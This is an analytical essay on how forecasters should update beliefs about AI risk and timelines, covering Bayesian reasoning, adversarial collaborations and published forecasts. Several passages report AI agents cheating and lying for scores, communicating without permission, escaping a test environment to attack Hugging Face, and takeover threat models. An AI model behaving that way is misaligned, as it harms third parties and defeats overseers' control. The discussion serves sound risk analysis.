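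The feedback loop is a separate assumption. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* put the chance that software progress would keep accelerating, once AI had fully automated AI research, at about 60%. This depends crucially on how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If that number is above 1, each improvement makes the next come sooner. Forethought's median was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. But METR found that human researchers were still in charge at Anthropic, so full automation had not yet happened. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* found no consensus on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or level off.

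Christiano (2026) gives the most explicit numbers, in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals when people can no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He sees a high risk of this within three years, and thinks it would be "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real risk is lower, because he doesn't expect them to go that fast, and he stresses that any such figure is a subjective opinion.

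*On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes an interview in which Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third if nobody slows down. Multiplying this by his 50% chance that such a race ends in takeover gives 17%, if a takeover follows quickly. This fits his statement that the risk over the next year is significantly above 10% if developers press ahead without precautions that slow them. If he had earlier given superintelligence within a year a 5% chance, with the same 50% chance of takeover, his one-year risk would have been 2.5%. The shorter timeline alone would then have raised that risk nearly sevenfold.

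Christiano supports the coin flip with evidence about how models behave. Training rewards models for high scores, and they increasingly cheat and lie to get those scores. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face and took over the computers running their own evaluation. Christiano thinks this unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim to seize full control. He also doubts that companies' risk assessments would reveal the problem in time, or that companies could safely pause while holding a dangerous model, since someone might steal it.

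These warnings are not independent. They rely heavily on the same METR report, Cotra thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her post, and Cotra and Christiano are married. Someone who has already updated on the report and one of these arguments should update much less on the others.

Critics reject different steps in the argument. Naam denies that benchmark trends describe real research, which would make the predicted dates later. Other critics described in Mother Jones note that recent gains needed huge amounts of money and computing power that may not remain available, or doubt that skill at AI research is enough to produce runaway danger. If a critic lowers the chance of a lasting feedback loop from 60% to 20% and changes nothing else, the risk that depends on it falls by two thirds, but the risk from AI that improves more slowly remains.

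The argument that faster progress raises the risk of catastrophe also depends on whether one escaped group of agents could lead to a takeover. thezvi agrees with Christiano that an incident like the one at Hugging Face could snowball if the models were much stronger, though he says the agents might instead get their reward and stop, or people might notice in time. He suspects that many people don't believe such an incident could be too hard to recover from. Someone who thinks recovery is likely should assign early arrival a much lower risk than Christiano does, even if she accepts all his predicted dates.

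## Why releases rarely settle disputes about AI risk

People who fear a catastrophe from AI and people who doubt it often expect much the same from the next model. Suppose one view gives an 80% chance that the model will set a record on some benchmark, and a rival view gives 70%. If the model sets the record, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. Someone undecided between the two views multiplies their even odds by this ratio, which raises their confidence in the first view from 50% to 53%.

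Ten independent records in a row give a ratio of

(0.8/0.7)¹⁰ ≈ 3.8

which would take her to 79%. But even if the first view is right, there is only an 11% chance of ten in a row. About eight successes and two failures would be more typical, and each failure has a ratio of 0.2/0.3, or 0.67. The total is then 1.3, which takes her to 56%. At that rate she would need about 90 results to reach a ratio of 10.

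Results from one model are rarely independent. Suppose that once the model has set one record, each further record has a 95% probability under the first view and 94% under the rival view. Ten records together then give a likelihood ratio of only 1.26 in favor of the first view.

### How a view absorbs a surprise

Views about AI risk also depend on assumptions about how fast businesses will adopt AI, whether developers can align it, and what will slow its effects. A surprising result can change these assumptions more than it changes the estimate of risk. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to a future in which AI capabilities stall, 40% to one in which they keep growing but people stay in control, and 10% to catastrophe. Then a developer releases a model that had a 20% chance of appearing if capabilities were about to stall and an 80% chance otherwise. Her credence in a stall falls from 50% to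 20%, but most of the lost probability goes to the future in which people stay in control, which rises from 40% to 64%. Her credence in catastrophe rises only to 16%.

Someone who was calm about AI risk for one reason before a release can be calm for another reason afterward and still have followed Bayes' rule exactly. An opponent may accuse her of moving the goalposts. The accusation would be fair if she had given the second reason no probability until she needed it, or if she ignored later evidence that people were losing control of AI systems.

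Similarly, good news may barely change the mind of someone who fears AI. If a new model behaves well in every test, developers may have aligned it, or it may have learned to look aligned. If she gives good behaviour a 95% chance in the first case and 85% in the second, seeing it multiplies her odds that the model is aligned by only about 1.12.

Other fields have this problem too. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes an *adversarial collaboration* on theories of consciousness, which is a study that people with opposing views design together. An experiment often tests one theory directly, while the others need extra assumptions to predict its result. Supporters of those other theories have little confidence in such predictions, so a failed prediction gives them little reason to doubt their theory.

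### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find evidence that would change minds about AI risk. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other members of the effective altruism movement suggested the worried participants. For eight weeks the two groups read, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The institute published the results in 2024.

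The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives these figures, in which the forecasts are medians:

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 AI experts | 11 AI experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
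| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

An existential catastrophe here means extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so the term excludes a takeover that most people survive. One reader commented that extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome of some kind.

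The small shift in estimates had little to do with the arguments. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to growing attention to AI from the public and policymakers after GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so the dispute wasn't simply a misunderstanding. Both groups thought very capable AI would probably arrive this century, but they disagreed about whether it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. A release that only brings capable AI closer provides little evidence on any of these questions.

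### Why the best question narrowed the gap by 5%

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about the risk by 2100. The institute scored each crux on its *value of information*, which is how much the answer should change one person's credence, and its *value of discrimination*, which is how much the answer should narrow the gap between two people's credences.

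For at least half of each group, some crux was 5% to 10% as informative as learning for certain whether AI would cause the catastrophe. The institute gives an example of such a question for a concerned person who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer will be yes, which would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and an 80% chance that it will be no, which would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates average 25%, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

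The best crux for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap for the median pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, about 5%.

Conservation of expected evidence helps explain why the researchers could not do better. If two people agree on how likely a question is to resolve yes, neither person's credence should move on average. The average gap between them therefore stays the same, provided the person with the higher credence still has the higher one after either answer. A question can narrow the average gap only if they would update on the answer and disagree about what it will be.

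Take a simplified pair. The concerned person is at 25%, gives the finding a 50% chance, and would move to 30% if it came and 20% if it did not. The sceptic is at 1%, gives it a 30% chance, and would move to 2.4% or 0.4%. An onlooker who splits the difference gives the finding a 40% chance, and so expects them to end up at 24% and 1.2%. In a case like this, where both would become more worried by a yes and the concerned person thinks it more likely, the expected narrowing is

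½ × (difference in their chances of a yes) × (sum of their swings) = ½ × 0.2 × (10 + 2) = 1.2 points

which is also 5% of the gap. The formula rewards questions that matter to both people, and these were scarce. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI that visibly sought power. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes for everyone.

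Evidence that both groups interpret in the same way can widen the gap between their estimates. If they agreed that ten records had a combined likelihood ratio of 3.8 in favour of catastrophe, the concerned group would go from 20% to 49% and the sceptics from 0.12% to 0.45%. The sceptics would need a ratio of about 208 to reach 20%, which would take 40 consecutive records at 1.14 each.

The institute asked about each crux separately, so it doesn't know how people would react to several answers together. It also found that both groups would learn a lot from whether their peers had changed their minds by 2030. This makes sense if the peers have seen new evidence, but not if they are all waiting for one another.

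Later work has mostly confirmed that persuasion is hard. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported on the institute's earlier tournament, where neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, despite incentives to share good arguments. *Why They Disagree* (2025) compared arguments about AI on a popular podcast and also found that people disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, not morals. In the acceleration pilot, a similar split remained even when people imagined that progress had become much faster.

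Disputes about AI risk may not be unusually hard to settle. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

### *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*

Two widely read works from April 2025 present opposing views of AI. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, describes AI that automates its own research and soon far surpasses people. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. They described what they saw as the median outcome but did not try to give probabilities, so nobody can calculate exact likelihood ratios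 between the two views.

That July, members of both teams spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The two teams and the researcher Nicholas Carlini set out what they agree and disagree about in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They use "strong AGI" to mean AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well and more cheaply.

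| Observation | *AI 2027* team | Narayanan and Kapoor | Value as a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI beats experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years | Likely | Likely | Almost none |
| AI still can't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029 | Not very surprising | Not very surprising | Little |
| Automated AI research leads to a rapid jump in capability | Expected | Real-world bottlenecks should prevent it | High |
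| Strong AGI exists and is in use by 2035 | More likely than not | Their view would have failed | Very high |
| People still outperform AI at many jobs in 2050 | Unlikely, given their dates for strong AGI | Expected | High, but very late |

The earliest results are therefore the least useful for settling the dispute. Even when AI beats experts on a benchmark, the two teams draw different conclusions. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks are poor measures of whether AI can do a job, while the *AI 2027* team thinks some are important evidence that AI will soon automate AI research.

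A surprise can also count against both views. The teams agreed that in early 2029 AI would probably not be able to discover new science independently. A year later, Mother Jones described leading models as already superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics. If that qualifies as new science, it counts against the shared forecast and hardly favours either team.

METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is similar. It surprised the *AI 2027* team, whose most aggressive forecast gave it a probability under 4%. If Narayanan and Kapoor would have given it 1%, the ratio between the two probabilities is at most 4, although anyone who held either view should have been very surprised. Narayanan and Kapoor might not treat the estimate as a test of their view. They argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that benefits and harms come when people deploy AI,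 even if AI improves itself. But they have also acknowledged that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, so METR's report should have made them somewhat less confident in it.

Narayanan and Kapoor call their own thesis "a very weak claim". A weak claim is easier to defend, but it also gains less when it turns out to be right. They were consistent after GPT-5, when they warned that people who had adopted their view out of disappointment might not have understood the thesis. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls the main disagreement "paradigmatic". It forecast that self-improvement would begin within two to ten years and produce AI that would overcome the limits Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

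Accurate predictions about AI capabilities do little to settle disputes about risk. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a scenario for the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor say his predictions about the technology were "eerily accurate" but that he was mostly wrong about its effects on society, and he has conceded the second point. Each side can therefore cite the scenario in its favour.

People can also choose between different measures of the same period. The newsletter Second Thoughts cited the *AI 2027* team's own estimates that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, but that AI's contribution to research speed was only 17% of what was predicted. By November 2026, METR's report had estimated that this contribution was ahead of the scenario. AI's contribution to research speed is a better test than a benchmark record because *AI 2027* made a specific forecast of it, but outsiders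 need to be able to trust the measurement.

A second useful quantity is the gap between benchmarks and real work. Both teams accept the gap but disagree about its size. Naam calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks by more than 100 times. That is less than seven doublings, so at one doubling every four months, performance on real work would catch up in just over two years. If the gap keeps widening instead, as Naam thinks it will, the evidence increasingly favours Narayanan and Kapoor.

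Longer and messier tests may help settle these disputes. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list CRUX, a project they launched with many others in April 2026 to evaluate AI on such tasks. Both teams would need to write down their predictions before each test.

### The Hugging Face attack as evidence

How models behave might separate the two sides better than what they can do. The sceptics in the institute's study had said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds more than theory would. Something close to this happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that, according to METR and Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents communicated without permission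 and about 700 joined the attack.

Some people who feared AI had predicted incidents of this kind. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (April 2025) predicted worse information security and "more rogue agents" than the *AI 2027* scenario described. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) listed warning signs for loss of control five months before the attack. Afterwards, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* matched the year's incidents to those signs. But a list of warning signs without probabilities can fit many different events, so the match is weaker evidence than a forecast would have been.

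Narayanan and Kapoor could not have been very surprised by the agents' misconduct, because they and the *AI 2027* team had agreed in the joint statement that AI systems would remain misaligned, often in ways that tests miss. The failure to contain the agents fits their view less well, because they expect people and organisations to stay in control. In their essay, they argued that an AI system would have to prove reliable in less critical settings before anyone gave it consequential decisions. They could reply that this was a test and not a deployment, but the test still harmed another company.

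Once the attack became public, people interpreted it in very different ways:

- **AI is close to escaping control.** Cotra thought the attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026). 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* warned that the agents could have done far more damage to a target with weaker security, and that loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years.
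- **OpenAI was careless.** Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argued that talk of rogue agents distracts investigators from managers' decisions. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, said that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents.
- **The story was mostly publicity.** John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, made this argument in Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*. He said that language models were steadily getting better at finding security flaws, which defenders could use too.
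- **The facts were bad but the language was misleading.** Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who accepted that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" but objected to a podcaster's description of them as secret civilisations. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, thought that years of stories about AI breaking free had primed people to react this way.

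The publicity explanation is the weakest. Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI admitted responsibility, and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* points out that OpenAI did not notice the attack for several days and that the police became involved. Thickstun also spoke in July, before METR and Redwood Research published their findings. Still, Lawfare describes OpenAI's response as turning a real failure into an advertisement.

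The charge of carelessness is much stronger, but it is compatible with the fear that AI will escape control. If a leading company cannot isolate its own models, it is bad news whoever is to blame. The two sides disagree about whether ordinary precautions would have been enough.

Behaviour does discriminate better than capability scores, but only on some questions. Here is how one forecaster might have updated, if she had thought before July that an incident like this had a 16% chance of happening by then:

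| Claim | Chance of the incident if true | If false | Ratio | Her credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable agents will often break rules to get high scores | 30% | 3% | 10 | 48% → 90% |
| Companies cannot reliably contain their strongest models | 30% | 10% | 3 | 30% → 56% |
| AI will cause a catastrophe this century | 25% | 15% | 1.7 | 10% → 16% |

With the same likelihood ratio of 1.7, someone at 0.12% would rise only to 0.2%. *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control*, in The Indian Express, reports that the agents were trying to get better results on a test and that some of their tasks were effectively impossible to do as intended. The attack is therefore good evidence about what models do under that kind of pressure, but much weaker evidence that they would try to keep power over people.

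More incidents came to light after July, including smaller ones at Anthropic and Meta, but she should not multiply their likelihood ratios as if they were independent, because several came from similar security tests with similar faults. In Anthropic's case, the model was told that it had no internet access and was given no limits on what it could attack, so it treated real systems as part of the exercise. Companies and researchers were also looking harder by then, so they would have found more incidents even if agents were misbehaving no more often than before.

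Whether agents escape again after companies improve their precautions will be a better test. Suppose an observer gives even odds to two explanations, that the test environments were badly built or that capable agents will routinely get around restrictions. She puts the chance of another serious escape within a year of the improvements at 20% if the first explanation is right and 70% if the second is. An escape would raise her confidence in the second explanation from 50% to 78%, and a year without one would lower it to 27%, provided that outsiders would hear about any escape.

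## Whether forecasters react too much or too little

If a forecaster records her credence after every release, two tests of those numbers can show whether she tends to react too much or too little. Neither test requires knowing what evidence she saw or how she should have interpreted it.

### Testing a series of credences

The *reversal test* checks whether a forecaster's past changes in credence predict her later ones. If her credences form a martingale, they don't. If her credence tends to rise and then fall back, she overreacts at first. If one rise tends to be followed by another, she reacts too little at first. The test statistic is calculated by multiplying each change by the next one, adding up the products, and dividing by the sum of the squares of all the changes except the last. Conservation of expected evidence implies a value near zero. A negative value suggests overreaction and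 a positive one underreaction.

Augenblick and Rabin's *movement test* compares the sum of the squared changes in a forecaster's probability, p, with the fall in her uncertainty, p(1 − p). The two should be equal on average. *Excess movement*, the amount by which the squared changes exceed that fall, suggests overreaction.

Suppose she starts with a 30% credence that AI will be able to run its own research by the end of 2028, and changes it after each of five releases:

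| Release | Credence | Change | Change squared | Change × previous change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | | | | 0.2100 |
| 1 | 45% | +0.15 | 0.0225 | | 0.2475 |
| 2 | 35% | −0.10 | 0.0100 | −0.0150 | 0.2275 |
| 3 | 50% | +0.15 | 0.0225 | −0.0150 | 0.2500 |
| 4 | 40% | −0.10 | 0.0100 | −0.0150 | 0.2400 |
| 5 | 45% | +0.05 | 0.0025 | −0.0050 | 0.2475 |
| Total | | | 0.0675 | −0.0500 | rose by 0.0375 |

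The first four squared changes add up to 0.065, so the reversal test gives −0.05/0.065, or −0.77. On average, she took back about three quarters of each change at the next release. Over all five changes, her movement was 0.0675 and her uncertainty rose by 0.0375, so her excess movement was 0.105.

If she had instead underreacted and gone from 50% to 90% in five steps of 8 points, each rise would have predicted the next. Her movement would have been only 0.032, a fifth of the 0.16 by which her uncertainty fell.

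Both tests need far more than five changes. A little algebra shows that each change contributes this much to the excess movement:

(1 − 2 × old credence) × change

Her five contributions were 0.06, −0.01, 0.045, 0 and 0.01. The square root of the sum of their squares is 0.076, a rough measure of how much excess movement luck alone would produce, so her total of 0.105 is unremarkable. If she averaged 0.105 over 20 unrelated questions, luck would typically account for only about 0.017, and she could be confident that she overreacts.

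The formula also shows a weakness in the movement test, which counts any move towards 50% as excess movement and any move away from 50% as a shortfall. Carlsmith raised his credence in catastrophe from 5% to above 10%, and the test counts this as excess movement, although people usually criticise such a revision for coming too late.

A third method needs only two credences per question. In *Martingale Score*, He, Qiu and colleagues (2025) check whether starting credences predict later changes. They should not if the changes average zero from every starting point. The researchers tested language models, comparing each model's first expressed opinion with the one it expressed after reasoning at length. The models tended to become surer of whatever they had leaned towards at the start, and those that did so more were less accurate on forecasting questions. Another language model judged how confident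 each answer sounded, so these are not credences that the models stated themselves. Human forecasters can apply the same method to their own written probabilities.

### Weak signals and strong ones

Psychologists used to think that people mostly react too little. But none of the more than 500 experimental treatments in a survey of 21 papers used a signal that was right less than 60% of the time. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) tested weaker signals in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*.

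In the simplest version of their experiment, 500 people considered two equally likely possibilities and saw one signal that favoured one of them. They knew how often such a signal was right. If it was right 55% of the time, the correct credence in the favoured possibility was 55%. Across 16 signal strengths, people overreacted to signals that were right less than 60% of the time and underreacted to those that were right at least two thirds of the time. They treated the weakest signals as if they were twice as strong.

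A simple formula fits the results. If the strength of a signal is the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio, then

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

which gives these credences:

| How often the signal is right (and the correct credence) | Credence predicted by the formula |
|---|---|
| 51% | 52% |
| 55% | 56% |
| 64% | 64% |
| 80% | 76% |
| 90% | 83% |

When participants could buy signals, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. They also gave too little weight to the number of signals they had seen. Participants who scored low on a test of careful reasoning made larger errors in both directions, and practice reduced the errors.

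The stakes in the laboratory were small, so Augenblick and colleagues also applied the movement test to markets. They used over 5 million bets on more than 20,000 sporting events, and over 4 million daily prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. Nobody can observe how strong each piece of news was, but news usually reveals more about an outcome as it gets closer. Prices moved more than the fall in uncertainty could justify early in a match or months before an option expired, and too little near the end. In the options market, the switch came about two weeks before expiry. Option prices are an imperfect record of belief because they also depend on investors' attitudes to risk, but the betting market showed the same pattern.

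If forecasters treat AI news in the same way, they will overreact to an ordinary benchmark record and underreact to strong evidence. They would treat a record with a likelihood ratio of 1.14 as if the ratio were 1.21. They would treat an employee's leak with a ratio of 20 as if the ratio were 7.6, so a forecaster at 10% would rise to 46% instead of 69%. These figures come from applying a laboratory formula well outside the conditions of the original experiments, so only their direction deserves much trust.

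The results suggest how people can react too much to each launch and too little to a whole year of launches, because they give too much weight to each record and too little to how many there have been. The likely error also depends on how far off the answer is. A credence in catastrophe this century is like the price of an option months from expiry, so it is more likely to move too much. A forecast of next month's benchmark scores is more like a forecast made in the last minutes of a match, which is more likely to move too little. This may be why most forecasters in the short-range tournament that Atanasov and colleagues studied would have done slightly better with larger updates.

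### The AI Futures Project's dates

Few people have published as many dated AI forecasts as Kokotajlo and Lifland. Their recent medians refer to different milestones:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
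| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The January dates followed a revision in the other direction. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, moved the group's modelled date for full coding automation three to five years later. The revision came more from improvements to the model than from new evidence, so it falls largely outside the averaging rule, which covers new data but not new ideas about how to use old data. Lifland's date moved less than the model's. He had already put a similar milestone in 2030, about a year later than the old model did, because he suspected that the old model contained mistakes. The new model clashed with Kokotajlo's intuition that coding automation was close, but he decided that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly deferred to the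 model. The model's failure in November suggests that he deferred too much.

Part of the small change in August may come from a new definition. Until then, the forecasters had not settled whether their dates allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down. From August, as Lifland and colleagues explain, the forecasters assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which can only make their dates earlier.

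After the December revision, several newspapers misleadingly wrote that Kokotajlo had delayed his prediction of 2027. AI Futures Project points out in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the newspapers had compared the year he once thought most likely with a later median. His median for AGI, which the group defines as AI at least as good as top experts at nearly all mental work, was already 2028 when *AI 2027* appeared, and Lifland's was 2031.

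The same post lists their AGI medians over several years, which allows a rough reversal test. Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018, then moved to 2050, 2030, 2029 and, by the end of 2022, 2027. It moved later three times during 2025 and again in January 2026, when it reached December 2030. That April it moved about a year and a half earlier. Lifland's median moved earlier five times, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then later to 2035, and then earlier again.

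Most changes went in the same direction as the previous one, but this is only weak evidence of underreaction. The oldest entries are guesses, since Kokotajlo's 2070 median is inferred from a 30% credence in AGI by 2040. Neither man recorded every time he reconsidered his forecast and left it unchanged. Even a perfectly consistent forecaster's medians don't have to obey the averaging rule. To test themselves properly, they would need to record their credence in a fixed claim, such as AGI by the end of 2030, on dates chosen in advance.

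### Why a run in one direction proves little

Forecast dates for advanced AI have mostly moved earlier since 2020, when Cotra published a report based on *biological anchors*. She used the human brain to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI, and estimated when someone could afford it. Her median was 2050. Davidson's later model used the same approach but added the effect of AI on AI research, and gave 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected, and with the newer data his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project.

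The pattern of forecasts moving earlier depends on whose forecasts you pick and where you start, so it doesn't show that forecasters in general should have seen the change coming and moved all the way at once. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and by 1999 he had moved it to 2040. In November 2020, months after Cotra's report, Kokotajlo gave roughly even odds that humanity would pass a point of no return by 2030. He has moved both ways since then and is now close to where he started.

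Even an unbroken run of changes in the same direction is weak evidence that one forecaster is updating badly. If each change is equally likely to go either way, five in a row will all go the same way one time in 16. The same run from a hundred forecasters is much weaker evidence than a hundred independent runs would be, because they all watched the same companies release the same models. A handful of events account for much of the movement in AI since 2020.

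Forecasters also copy one another. Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 mainly because an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic convinced him. Lifland moved from 2038 to 2035 in 2024 at least partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. If two friends each move halfway towards the other's forecast, an observer learns nothing about AI from their revisions.

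A careful forecaster who is still learning the rate of progress can move her estimate in the same direction several times in a row without making a mistake. Suppose she thinks an index rises by 14 points a year, give or take 4, and that luck adds or subtracts about 4 points in any one year. If the index then gains 20 points a year for four years, Bayes' rule raises her estimate to 17, then 18, 18.5 and 18.8. An onlooker who knew the true rate could have predicted every move, but she couldn't because she didn't know it.

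If the rate is slowly rising, the run lasts longer. If the yearly gains are 20, 22, 24 and 26 points, her estimates will be 17, 18.7, 20 and 21.2, and she will fall further behind each year after the second. She wrongly assumed a constant rate, and she needs several years of data to find that out. After several misses in the same direction, she should give more weight to the possibility that the rate is changing.

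The passage of time without AGI is enough to move forecast dates later. If AGI has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, the median date is always about six and a half years away, so every year without AGI pushes it back by a year. Someone whose median stays at 2030 from 2025 to 2027 has therefore come to expect faster progress.

A Metaculus forecast combines the predictions of many people, who don't all update on the same day. If some news should move everyone by 9 points, and a different third of them revisit the question each week, their average will rise by 3 points a week for three weeks. The reversal test would then indicate underreaction, even though each person moved by the right amount as soon as they looked. Metaculus also has questions about more than one kind of AGI. One is about "weakly general" AI, an easier standard that Lifland, answering in 2020, expected to be met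 in 2041.

Forecast dates for AGI have not moved steadily earlier. One Metaculus date moved from 2030 to 2033 within a year. Around the 30 model releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied, Metaculus's date moved earlier 17 times and later 13 times, a split that coin tosses would often produce. But the probability on a separate question, whether human-level AI would arrive before 2040, rose by about one point on average around each release. Unless the probability usually fell back between releases, the forecasters were adjusting too slowly.

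Forecasts of narrower capabilities give better evidence of underreaction, because they resolve quickly and people wrote them down. Lifland wrote in 2022 that he and the Metaculus crowd had "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks. Cotra guessed too low in early 2026, and so did the expert panel a few months later. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research about large software tasks, says he expected the time horizon on work that is easy and cheap to check to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but it turned out to be about 20 times as long. He had erred the other way in 2025, when he thought very fast progress was quite plausible and it did not happen. On balance these forecasters seem to have underestimated what AI could do, but they are a small group who read each other's work, so their errors may not be independent.

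### Was METR's report new evidence?

By November 2026, anyone who followed AI had read months of warnings from the companies. In thezvi's view, people who changed their minds after METR's report were correcting an earlier failure to update. He wrote that people with inside information were already "shouting from the rooftops", and asked what others thought that information contained. Anyone could also have extended Anthropic's published graph of how much of its research AI was doing. He thought major updates were probably wise, but objected that people had needed "three people from METR" before they would believe what Anthropic and OpenAI said about themselves.

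Whether thezvi is right depends on how much those earlier claims should have moved forecasters. Suppose a forecaster gave a 20% chance to Anthropic's pace having roughly doubled. She thought there was a 90% chance that the company's staff would talk as they did if it had, and a 60% chance if it hadn't, since they were enthusiasts with shares to sell. Their claims then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and take her to 27%. If METR's report has a ratio of 4, it takes her to 60%. Her update in November was large even though she had ignored nothing in the summer. If she should have given the staff's claims a ratio of 6, she should have been at 60% before METR reported, and thezvi's complaint is fair. But even then, the report should have moved her to 86%.

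There was good reason to trust METR more than the staff. Its researchers had not expected a large acceleration before they saw the data, so their agreement was stronger evidence than that of people who were already enthusiastic. McCandlish of Anthropic said in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat that outsiders find it difficult to get a strong sense of the rate of progress because most of the research happens inside the companies. But METR's confirmation was only partly independent, because it relied on Anthropic's scores and interviews with Anthropic's staff, and any fault in those would have misled both METR and the staff.

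Insiders' public statements were also less clear than thezvi suggests. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reader who relied on the public report would have estimated too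 low a figure for the speedup.

By the autumn thezvi's case was stronger. The difference between the 1.7 times in Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card and METR's later estimate of 1.9 is small compared with METR's range of 1.3 to 3. Anyone who learned only in November that Anthropic had sped up had missed earlier evidence. METR's judgement about the cause was newer, as was its finding that nothing it saw seemed likely to block further progress within 12 months. Both bear more directly on timelines than another estimate of the pace does. METR was tentative about the finding on further progress, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the project.

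The AI Futures Project is the best-documented case. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that AI company researchers they respected expected automated research sooner than the group itself did. They reasoned that if nobody at the companies had expected automated coding by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it, so some researchers expecting it had to be at least some evidence for it. This reasoning applies conservation of expected evidence to testimony, but they gave the testimony little weight because many other researchers disagreed.

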